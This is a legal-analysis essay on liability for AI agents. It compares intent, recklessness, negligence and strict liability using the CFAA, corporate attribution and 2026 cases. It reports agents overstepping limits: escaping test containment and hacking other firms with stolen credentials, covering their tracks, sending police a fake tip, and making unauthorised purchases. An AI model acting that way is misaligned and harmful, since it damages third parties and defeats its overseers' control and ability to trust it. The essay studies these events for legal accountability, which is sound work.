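# Negligence and Intent in Liability for AI Agents, and What Firms Must Show

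## AI agents, the parties behind them and the levels of legal fault

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Firms use agents to write and run code, answer customers, order goods and manage files. When an agent causes harm, a court has to decide whether anyone must pay for it and, in serious cases, whether anyone has committed a crime. Courts mostly have to apply rules older than the technology, and those rules usually depend on what a person meant, knew or ought to have done. It is unsettled how far they apply to software that acts by itself. After OpenAI and Anthropic models broke out of containment and hacked other companies in 2026, Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found that the law gave no clear answer about who was liable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's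 AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that the White House nonetheless prefers lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe.

### What separates an agent from a chatbot

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls language models "copilots", which produce content on request, and agents "autopilots", which act towards a goal on a user's behalf. For liability, the difference is whether a person acts between the software's output and the harm. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The chatbot only gave him information, and he lost money when he relied on it and bought a full-price ticket. A Canadian tribunal later held the airline responsible.

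OpenAI released Operator, a web-browsing agent, in January 2025. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) describes how it spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without the reporter's approval.

Agents also choose their own intermediate steps. *AI and the Law* (2025), by the Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of a person who asks an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into parts, chooses a destination, searches for rooms within the budget, then buys the flights and downloads the boarding passes, all without anyone having written that list of steps. In ordinary software, a programmer fixes the response to each input. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares this to a vending machine that releases a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. An agent's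 developers and deployers, by contrast, do not fully determine its behaviour in advance.

An AI agent can cause harm by taking a step that nobody requested, even when its instructions and goal are lawful. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) gives the example of a customer-retention agent instructed to reduce cancellations. The agent finds that aggressive, guilt-laden messages lower the cancellation rate, and it escalates until it is harassing people.

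How much damage an agent can do depends on its permissions, meaning the accounts, data and actions it can technically reach, regardless of its instructions. The reporter had logged Operator into his grocery account, which held his payment details. OpenAI had built a safeguard to stop the agent from making irreversible transactions without express permission, but it failed. Without the login, the same mistake would have cost him nothing. *Who Owns This Agent?* lists "overscoping", giving an agent more reach than its task needs, as one way a well-meaning operator causes harm. Overscoping is also a human decision, made on a particular date and usually recorded, so a court can examine it more easily than the inner workings of a model.

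### Developer, deployer and user

Three parties can be defendants. The developer builds the model or the agent product. The deployer, which some bills call the "operator", puts the agent into use and gives it access to data, accounts and tools. The user gives it a particular task. A hospital that buys a scheduling agent is a deployer, the company that sold it is a developer, and the receptionist who types the request is a user.

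Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, separate model providers from agent providers, because most companies that sell agents get the underlying model from someone else. Those companies may also train the model further before they sell it. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, application developers and users jointly shape what an agent does, which doesn't fit the single principal and single agent that agency law presupposes. One party can also hold two roles. The reporter in the eggs example was both user and victim, while a hospital patient may never learn that an agent handled their case. How a court would divide damages among these parties is a separate question from whether any of them is at fault.

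### Why the agent itself is not a defendant

Only a legal person can be a party to a lawsuit. *Should AI be given legal personality*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations that includes owning property, making contracts, and suing and being sued in one's own name. Humans and companies have legal personality, but AI systems do not. Nobody can therefore sue or prosecute an AI system, according to the Law Commission, as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025). Even if someone could sue an AI agent, a judgment against it would be worthless because it has no assets to pay it.

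In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act on another person's behalf and under their control, and who owes them duties of loyalty. Adrian McCullagh, of the University of Queensland, argues in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) that "AI agent" is only a functional and technological label, because software without legal personality cannot give the assent that a legal agency relationship requires.

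The law treats a company as a person even though it has no mind or body. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan offers a reason not to treat software the same way, in the abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). For two thousand years, non-human legal persons, from the Roman *universitas* to the modern corporation, have acted through human officeholders whom the authorities can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents can act on their own but have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human holds the responsible post.

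Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws against AI personhood between 2022 and 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and such bills commonly reflect a worry that companies will shift blame onto their software. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with an act that excludes artificial intelligence, software programs and machines of any type from the state code's definition of "person", according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The Law Commission thinks current AI systems may not be advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but wants the option discussed before more capable ones arrive.

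Ordinary people do not always share the lawyers' view. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) gave mock jurors accident scenarios. In the one about lost data, 37.1% of the responses assigned some fault to the AI system itself. One participant gave the system 35% of the blame for deleting the files, and added that it could delete them only if the deployer's parameters allowed it. Legal liability falls on the parties behind the system, so a person or company has to pay, whatever share of blame a juror gives the software.

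An AI agent's behaviour can matter in law even if the agent is not a legal person. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, separate status (whether the agent is a person) from attribution (when a court should treat what the agent did as intentional for a particular rule). A court could decide that an agent is not a person and still need to decide whether to treat its conduct as intentional.

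### The levels of fault

Lawyers rank fault by the defendant's state of mind. The standard American ranking comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that many states have drawn on. Its four levels, from highest to lowest, are purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability ranks below all four and requires no fault.

A hypothetical case shows how the levels of fault differ. A bookkeeping firm sets an agent to delete duplicate files from its storage. The agent wrongly classes a client's invoices as duplicates and deletes the only copies. Only the facts about the firm and its office manager change in the versions below.

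Under the Code, a person acts with purpose when causing the result is their "conscious object". Suppose the manager is in a dispute with the client over fees, wants the invoices gone, and words the task so that the agent will delete them. This version is easy to judge because the manager chose the harm and used the agent as a tool to cause it.

Knowledge requires less, because under the Code a person need only be aware that the result is practically certain. The manager acts with knowledge by running the agent after seeing that its test for duplicates matches every file in the client's folder, even if the manager has nothing against the client and only wants the disk space.

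Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a way that departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Here the manager has read a report that the agent deleted the wrong files in two of ten trial runs, and still runs it on live records with no backup. Loss is far from certain, but the manager knows of the danger and goes ahead.

In the negligence version, the manager did not know of the risk but should have. Nobody at the firm ran a trial or thought about what might go wrong, and the agent could delete files in every client's folder because that was the default setting. The distinction between negligence and recklessness matters most for AI agents, and it can depend on whether somebody opened an email warning of the risk.

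"Negligence" also means different things in criminal and civil law. The Code requires a gross deviation from reasonable care for a crime, but an ordinary lapse is enough for a civil claim for compensation. The firm may well owe the client money even if no one came close to committing a crime. English law makes a similar distinction. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) cites a test under which negligence is criminal only when it shows extreme disregard for life and safety, which losing invoices would not.

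Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its agent causes however careful it was. It would be liable even if it had tested the agent for a month, restricted it to a few folders and kept backups that failed on the night of the harm. The *Model Penal Code* confines "absolute liability" to minor violations and to other statutes whose makers plainly intended it. Civil law allows strict liability more often, chiefly in claims over defective products. However, Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, observes that notions of reasonableness now govern most of American product liability, and that it is still doubtful whether an AI system counts as a product.

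Under the Model Penal Code, proof of a higher level of fault also satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so proof of purpose satisfies a rule that requires only knowledge, and proof of knowledge satisfies one that requires only recklessness. If a criminal statute names no level, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness, so negligence is a crime only when a legislature has made it one.

### What a negligence claim requires

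In a negligence case the claimant, the person who suffered the harm, has to prove every element. American lawyers count four or five elements. The Supreme Court of Canada lists four, according to UBC Wiki: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant's behaviour fell below the standard of care, the claimant suffered damage, and the breach caused that damage both in fact and in law.

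In a negligence case, duty is rarely disputed, Choi explains, because modern US courts recognise a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. The dispute is usually over breach, which is whether the defendant acted as a reasonably prudent person would have in the same position. A jury normally decides this. Ignorance of a commonly used precaution is no excuse, and following industry practice is not a complete defence if the whole industry is careless.

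Under the "but for" test, the firm's carelessness is a factual cause of the loss if the invoices would have survived had the firm taken proper care. They plainly would have if the complaint is that the agent had needless power to delete. Causation is harder for the client to prove if the complaint is that nobody ran a trial, since the firm can reply that a trial would have revealed no problem.

Cause in law, which American lawyers call proximate cause, requires a link between the breach and the harm that is close enough to justify holding the defendant responsible. A remote or unforeseeable link is not enough. Choi argues that a developer who releases a volatile system without proper controls likely remains responsible, provided the general nature of the harm was foreseeable, even if the precise manner was not. Choi is therefore not persuaded that the agent's own choice breaks the chain of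 causation, as a stranger's crime sometimes does. The same reasoning seems to apply to a deployer who gives such a system the power to delete.

The last element, damage, is a bigger obstacle in agent cases than it looks. Risky conduct that harms nobody doesn't support a claim, so if the firm restores the invoices from a backup within an hour, the client has little to sue over. Negligence law developed around physical injury and property damage, and US courts often dismiss claims for purely financial loss, such as lost profits, leaving the parties to their contract. There are exceptions for professional malpractice and data breaches. Many agent errors, such as mistaken payments, cancelled orders and lost records, cause losses that are purely financial or close to it.

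### How sure the court must be

In a civil case, the claimant must show that each element is more likely than not. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it a preponderance of the evidence. Choi puts it at anything above 50%. A criminal prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which is a far heavier burden, according to PFPH Law's guide *What are the 4 elements of a negligence claim?* If the evidence makes it about 70% likely that the office manager read the report of the failed trials, a civil court can find that the manager knew of the risk, but a criminal jury should acquit on any offence that depends on that knowledge.

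The burden of proof is separate from the level of fault. Civil courts hear claims for deliberate wrongs, and a few crimes require only gross negligence. But higher levels of fault tend to come with the heavier burden of proof, so when a rule punishes only those with a guilty mind, the prosecutor must prove more and meet a higher standard of proof.

### The question that divides the positions

In the versions where the manager wanted the invoices gone or knew they would go, every theory of liability gives the same result. The theories differ when no human chose the harmful act. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that many legal rules depend on intention, and that these rules might immunise the use of AI from liability because present-day AI agents do not have intentions in the way that humans do. If the agent has no legally recognised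 mind and no person chose the deletion, it is unclear whose conduct a court should judge and by what standard.

One approach holds the firm liable only if some human acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, and otherwise leaves the loss with whoever suffered it. A second judges the firm by the care it took in choosing, testing, limiting and supervising the agent. A third compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reasonable person doing the same job and holds the firm liable for any shortfall. A fourth, strict liability, makes the firm pay in every case. If the bookkeeping firm was careless, it avoids liability only under the first approach. If the firm was careful but the agent still deleted files that any competent bookkeeper would have checked, it is liable to the client only under the third and fourth.

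## The case for liability only where a person meant or knew of the harm

The narrowest of the four approaches requires that some human was at least reckless. Under it, the bookkeeping firm would be liable for the manager who wanted the invoices gone, and probably for the one who had read about the failed trials, but not for the one who never thought about the matter. The director of the FBI and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) argued along these lines in September 2026, and the main federal hacking statute already works this way.

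### Why punishment needs a guilty mind

A criminal conviction marks a person as a wrongdoer and can put them in prison, and most legal systems reserve it for people who chose to do wrong. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a man had collected spent bomb casings from an Air Force range and sold them as scrap for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The Supreme Court threw out his conviction because the trial judge had not let the jury consider that belief. An engineer who starts a test run honestly believing that the test environment has no route to the internet is in much the same position. If the agent gets out and breaks into another company's systems, the engineer was wrong about a fact and perhaps careless, but did not choose to break in.

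Makers of general-purpose tools also argue that almost anything useful in an office is useful to a fraudster, and that they usually can't tell which customer is which. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an attack by letting a terrorist group use their platforms. The companies knew in general that the group had accounts, but the Court required conscious and culpable participation in the attack itself. On the same reasoning, a developer whose agent books travel for a million people does not become a criminal when one of them uses it to follow an ex-partner. Under an intent rule, firms also know in advance what is required of them, which is not to order the harm and to stop once they know about it.

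Supporters of this view dislike calling AI agents "rogue" because the word makes the software sound like the culprit. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), argues that the agents in the 2026 hacking incidents were following people's instructions to reach a goal by any means necessary. On this view, a court should identify who wrote the goal and who started the run, and examine what those people meant or knew.

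These arguments concern punishment, so they are weaker when the only issue is who pays for the lost invoices. An order to compensate a client doesn't make anyone a criminal. If the firm doesn't pay, the loss falls on the client, who didn't choose it either. A defender of the intent rule can reply that civil claims also discourage useful products, or that the parties can deal with the risk in their contract. That may be right, but these points are about costs and incentives, and the culpability argument does little to support them.

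### Andrew Ferguson's version

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson accused companies of describing agents in human terms to shield themselves from liability for outcomes they had caused (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would wonder what to do about the tool. Bolt (2026), in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*, summed up the message as accountability for human operators. Ferguson also said it was too early for new laws and that the FTC should first use the powers it has.

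Ferguson's earlier votes show when he thinks makers should be liable. In September 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he argued that the "unfairness" part of the FTC Act requires proof of a substantial injury that consumers could not avoid, and that the agency was stretching its authority by penalising a developer because other people might misuse a multipurpose tool. By the end of 2025, when Ferguson was chair, the agency had vacated the Rytr order. Yet he supported the Commission's case, also brought in September 2024, against DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to a "robot lawyer" without, the Commission alleged, testing whether it performed as well as a human one. DoNotPay made the misleading claims itself, whereas any false reviews written with Rytr's tool would have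 come from its customers.

Ferguson's position still does not rest purely on intent. The FTC can show a deceptive practice without proving that a firm meant to deceive anyone. It has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, although nobody suggests that they wanted their agents to hack anyone. So he protects the maker of a lawful tool from blame for what its customers do, but he is stricter with a firm that runs the tool itself. His remark about tools also fits best where the agent did what somebody told it to do. In the hacking incidents, the instructions were harmless and the agents broke in without being told to.

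He told the audience that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan treats this as a de facto standard that will require firms to keep tamper-proof logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. If liability depends on what people meant, such logs are likely to be the best evidence either side has.

### How a court finds intent in a firm

Courts attribute a human's state of mind to a firm because a firm has no mind itself. In US federal law, since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company can be guilty of a crime that any employee, however junior, commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. A company policy against the conduct is not a complete defence. The *Model Penal Code* is narrower. For most serious offences, it requires that the board or a "high managerial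 agent" authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated the crime.

English law started from a much stricter rule, under which only the knowledge and intent of the few people at the very top counted as the company's. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 loosened this for economic crimes such as fraud. A company now commits the offence if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the business. The UK government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill in 2025 to extend the rule to all offences.

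Spoofing by a trading agent is one example. Spoofing is a form of market manipulation in which a trader places large orders, planning to cancel them before anyone accepts. Other traders see the orders, think demand is rising and move the price, and the spoofer profits from a smaller, genuine order on the other side. The US statute on commodity markets defines the offence by the intent to cancel, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission said in 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough.

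Prosecutors have proved this kind of intent where software placed the orders. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, had a programmer build two programs that placed and cancelled orders within fractions of a second. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy. The programs had no intentions of their own, but Coscia's instructions made an innocent explanation unlikely. A jury convicted him, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction in 2017.

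Now suppose that a trader tells an AI agent only to make as much money as it can within the firm's risk limits, and the agent arrives at spoofing by trial and error. A prosecutor has three main ways to show that a human shared in the offence:

- **Instructions.** The trader's messages tell the agent to make the market look busier than it is. This is Coscia's case again with a different tool.
- **Knowledge.** A weekly report shows that the agent cancels nearly all of its large orders and that its profits follow the cancellations. The trader understands the pattern and keeps the agent running.
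- **Wilful blindness.** The trader suspects the pattern and asks colleagues to stop sending the report. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a person is wilfully blind who believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it, and US courts treat that as equal to knowledge.

The trader's rank also matters. In the US, a junior trader's knowledge can be enough to convict the bank. In England, the prosecutor would need to find a senior manager who was involved, which is harder in a large bank, where the people who read an agent's reports are several levels below senior management. If nobody read the reports or deliberately avoided reading them, the bank has committed no intent-based offence in either country, even if its agent severely distorted the market.

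UK and EU regulators can avoid that result. Their civil market abuse rules cover orders that give, or are likely to give, a misleading signal about supply or demand, and a regulator can bring a case without proving intent. The intent requirement therefore looks more like a choice about which cases deserve punishment than a fixed feature of market law.

### What the US hacking statute requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking. It creates several crimes, and victims of some can also sue. The crimes differ in what the prosecutor must show about the damage, but almost all begin with deliberate entry into a computer. The Act's term "protected computer" covers, in practice, almost any machine connected to the internet.

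| Offence | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Taking information from a protected computer | Intentional access without authorisation or beyond it | None stated |
| Entering a non-public US government computer | Intentional access without authorisation | None stated |
| Computer fraud | Knowing access without authorisation or beyond it | Intent to defraud |
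| Sending code or commands that cause damage | Knowing transmission (no access needed) | Intentional damage |
| Causing damage by a break-in, graver form | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
| Causing damage by a break-in, lesser form | Intentional access without authorisation | None stated |

A hacker can therefore be guilty of damage that nobody foresaw, but only if somebody meant to get in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit in the department, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge for the agent break-ins under the current statute.

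The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) takes the opposite view and relies on *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris released a self-replicating program that spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him, and the appeals court upheld his conviction. The comparison is imperfect because Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines, and only the extent of the damage surprised him. A firm whose agent escapes from a test never planned to enter anyone's machine.

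In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which tells the Attorney General to prioritise Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) cases against people who use AI to get into computers illegally. The order can't remove the need to prove intent. Civil claimants must prove it too, because their claims depend on a violation of the statute. Congress also barred CFAA suits over the negligent design of software, so a victim can't use the Act to sue a developer for building an agent carelessly.

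### The 2026 break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) explains that the agents were looking for information that would help them complete their assigned task. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research later found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and around 700 had taken part in the attack, according to Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*. In its account, published on 26 August, OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and described agents that persisted at apparently impossible tasks and took up one another's goals.

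Anthropic then reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions into outside organisations that it had not noticed. The circumstances differed from OpenAI's. Techdirt reports that some of the test prompts described everything around the agents as a simulation, but a configuration error had left the agents connected to the real internet. Meta disclosed that a "misconfiguration" had let one of its models reach the internet and hack another company, and Google made a similar disclosure. According to LawAI (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also reported a containment failure.

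Most of the legal argument depends on what the firms knew beforehand. OpenAI called its agents' behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented", and the companies all described the hacks as accidental results of testing. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of them was trying to do this. No public evidence shows that anyone at these firms asked an agent to enter another company's network. But the firms knew they were testing capable systems, and it is much less clear how carefully they checked that the test environments were sealed.

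When Tucker wrote on 24 September, the FBI had not publicly announced any criminal investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, had told a congressional hearing that the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", but should not punish someone who lawfully built a model that a criminal later altered. Patel's standard is narrower than the CFAA, which doesn't require that anyone created the tool for crime. It also doesn't obviously apply to a lawful model that does damage without any criminal's help.

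Other parts of the government were more active. Besides the FTC's investigation, Senator Josh Hawley opened one into the Hugging Face attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI firms to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. According to Stanciuc, the group warned that it would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". A firm can meet these demands without anyone deciding whether it broke the law.

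### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does

Under the CFAA, a court must decide both whether the firm meant to get in and who got in, and both can be difficult. A federal appeals court took up the second issue for the first time on 4 August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. Perplexity carried on, and Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts that in March 2026 the trial court barred the assistant from the site while the case went on. The court thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even though the customers had given theirs.

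The Ninth Circuit lifted that order, holding that, on these facts, the user and not the AI tool "accesses" the website, as summarized in Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The reasoning depends on how the product works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on how to navigate the page. The user's browser, not Perplexity, communicates directly with Amazon's servers, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the court added that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on the user's direction and Perplexity's instructions.

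The decision is preliminary. The panel found only that Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim, and it sent the case back to the trial court (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Congress could also change the law. A Senate bill, S. 5051, would let users appoint agents to deal with large platforms on the same terms as the users, and would stop platforms from simply excluding other companies' agents (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

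The ruling supports the intent theory's claim that there is a person behind every agent. It also moves the legal risk from the developer to the user, which may surprise users. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. If an American court applied the Ninth Circuit's reasoning to such a case, it might find that the man himself accessed the system. He would then have to argue that he wanted a place in the class and never intended a break-in.

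For the Hugging Face attack, the same reasoning points to OpenAI, since it was running the agents itself, with no separate customer. But no one had sent those agents to Hugging Face. The Ninth Circuit did not have to decide who accesses a computer that an agent picks for itself, because Perplexity's users had sent the assistant to Amazon.

### The objection that nobody may be liable

Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that existing law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made the same point to a Senate hearing on 30 September. Johnson quotes him as saying that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any detailed report on the OpenAI incident, the result would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's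 own confession. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) agrees that a human who knowingly did the same things would have committed a CFAA crime, and adds that an agent may simply be pursuing its assigned goal by methods that nobody authorised.

The intent rule has this gap because it requires a guilty person, and a firm that hands a task to an agent may remove the only person who would have been guilty. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to benefit OpenAI, US law would attribute the employee's intent to the company. When an agent does the employee's job, there is no intent to attribute. The rule may even reward a firm for delegating more and supervising less, although the doctrine of wilful blindness limits this somewhat.

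Weil's warning is right about much of criminal law, but it is too broad if it also covers civil claims. Ohm himself told senators that the FTC's powers and ordinary state tort law could hold AI firms to account in civil courts, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The victim of a break-in could sue for negligence, though such claims are difficult when the loss is purely financial. The gap is therefore real under a rule that makes intent the only route to liability, but narrower under one that requires intent for punishment and leaves compensation to negligence law. Ohm also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, which would close the gap by removing the need to prove either intent or negligence.

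### Finding intent in the system itself

Some scholars would look for intent in the agent's own behaviour. Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022) adapts criminal law's definitions of intent so that a court could apply them to a program. Roughly, a program intends a result if it had other actions available, could foresee that its action would cause the result, and aimed at that result. *Operational Agency*, a later proposal, uses an AI system's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent and its ability to predict consequences as a stand-in for foresight, then traces blame to the humans responsible.

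An investigator could test whether the trading agent meant to move the price by rerunning it in a simulated market where large orders have no effect on the price. If the agent stops placing the orders it used to place and then cancel, that is good evidence that it placed them to move the price. With a human trader, a court can only infer intent from emails and past trades.

Raj told Tucker that "the fact that an AI agent may intentionally be doing something" will be difficult to attribute to the companies. US law attributes employees' states of mind to their firms, and an AI agent isn't an employee. Under Gervais and Nay's distinction between status and attribution, a court could treat an agent's conduct as intentional for one particular rule without calling the agent a person. But the firm would then be guilty of an intention that no human in it had. That might be acceptable as a way to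 compensate victims, but punishing the firm on that basis would abandon the argument from culpability that justified the intent rule.

The theory would also produce some odd results. It might convict OpenAI and acquit Anthropic because of a sentence in a test prompt, although both firms failed to contain their agents. Anthropic's agents had been told that they were in a simulation, so on any definition modelled on human intent they made an honest mistake about whether the access was real, like the man with the bomb casings. OpenAI's agents covered their tracks, which usually counts as evidence of a guilty mind.

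Inferring intent from a program's design is easier to justify, because the design is evidence of what people chose. The design of Coscia's programs led to his conviction because they had hardly any use except spoofing. A general-purpose agent has many lawful uses, so its design is much weaker evidence of its maker's purpose. A prosecutor would need more specific evidence, such as that a firm kept a reward in place after seeing that it encouraged manipulation.

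### Treating risky deployment as recklessness

Another reply is that a company may be at fault for deciding to run the agent, even if nobody meant the break-in. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared it to keeping a tiger in an unlocked cage. The owner did not want the tiger to hurt anyone, but knew it could. Nelson told Tucker he wasn't sure he would call these models unlocked tigers. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, said the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents".

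This reply becomes stronger with every incident. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first organisation to suffer such an escape could claim not to have known that it was possible. Kajunju thinks later cases are "at a minimum knowing". That seems to go too far. A firm that has read about Hugging Face knows only that agents sometimes escape, which is well short of the practical certainty that knowledge requires. Such a firm is aware of a substantial risk, so if it goes ahead with a badly sealed test environment, recklessness describes its fault well. The argument applies better to tests run after the summer of 2026 than to Anthropic's three intrusions, which had already happened when the company went looking for them.

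Under the CFAA, however, recklessness matters only for the damage, and only after the prosecutor has proved an intentional entry. A reckless test that ends in an unintended break-in is still not an offence. The reply is stronger under statutes that specify no state of mind, where the *Model Penal Code* makes recklessness sufficient, but Congress did not write its hacking laws that way.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

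The remaining option is to change the statute. On 1 October 2026, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which aims to make operators and developers liable for hacking incidents, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that day that they had introduced it. The fullest account of its terms is a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), which describes a three-part amendment to the CFAA.

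The operator provision covers those who deploy an agent. They would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Roll Call describes this as liability for reckless deployment. Under either description, an operator must have a guilty mind to be liable. The Australian with the fitness class would probably not be liable unless he knew that his agent was likely to hack into systems.

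Reports differ only on the standard for developers. Roll Call wrote of "reckless design", and Hawley told the hearing that the makers should be responsible if they build a product "in a reckless kind of way". But the Roll Call article described a bill that Hawley was still planning to introduce. Accounts written after the announcement describe a lower standard. In 葉's version, a developer is liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Stanciuc likewise describes a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. "Should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence terms, so if the later accounts are right, a developer could commit a federal crime without being aware of any risk.

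The enforcement part would let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general bring cases against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit the Act's hacking offences. State enforcement could matter a good deal if the FBI keeps to the narrow policy Patel described.

The bill was still a proposal when Stanciuc wrote on 10 October, and it faces opposition. The White House prefers existing liability law to new rules, and most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stressed competition with China. Bailey doubts that an amendment would solve the problem, because statutes like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral. Even if the bill passes, the companies could not be prosecuted under it for what their agents did in the summer of 2026, because the Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws.

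A supporter of the intent rule could accept the operator limb with few changes, but not the developer limb as 葉 describes it. The developer limb would punish a firm for failing to notice what its agent could do, and the firm's defence would depend almost entirely on whether its safeguards were reasonable.

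## The case for judging whether the firm took reasonable care

Under an intent rule, the bookkeeping firm owes its client nothing if nobody there considered what the agent might delete. A negligence rule can make the firm liable for that failure. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, so a lot depends on how well negligence works.

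### Ayres and Balkin's argument

Ayres and Balkin argue that AI agents have no intentions, which leaves a gap in criminal law, copyright and free speech law wherever a rule depends on intention. Courts faced this problem before AI, because nobody can observe another person's thoughts. Sometimes they ascribe an intention, treating a person who acts knowing that harm is substantially certain as having intended it. At other times they ignore intention and measure conduct against an external standard such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. The law would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires that a human acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use a program would instead have to take reasonable care.

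In a short version for the Oxford law faculty's blog, Ayres and Balkin say "the real parties in interest" are those who design, deploy and use AI, not the software.

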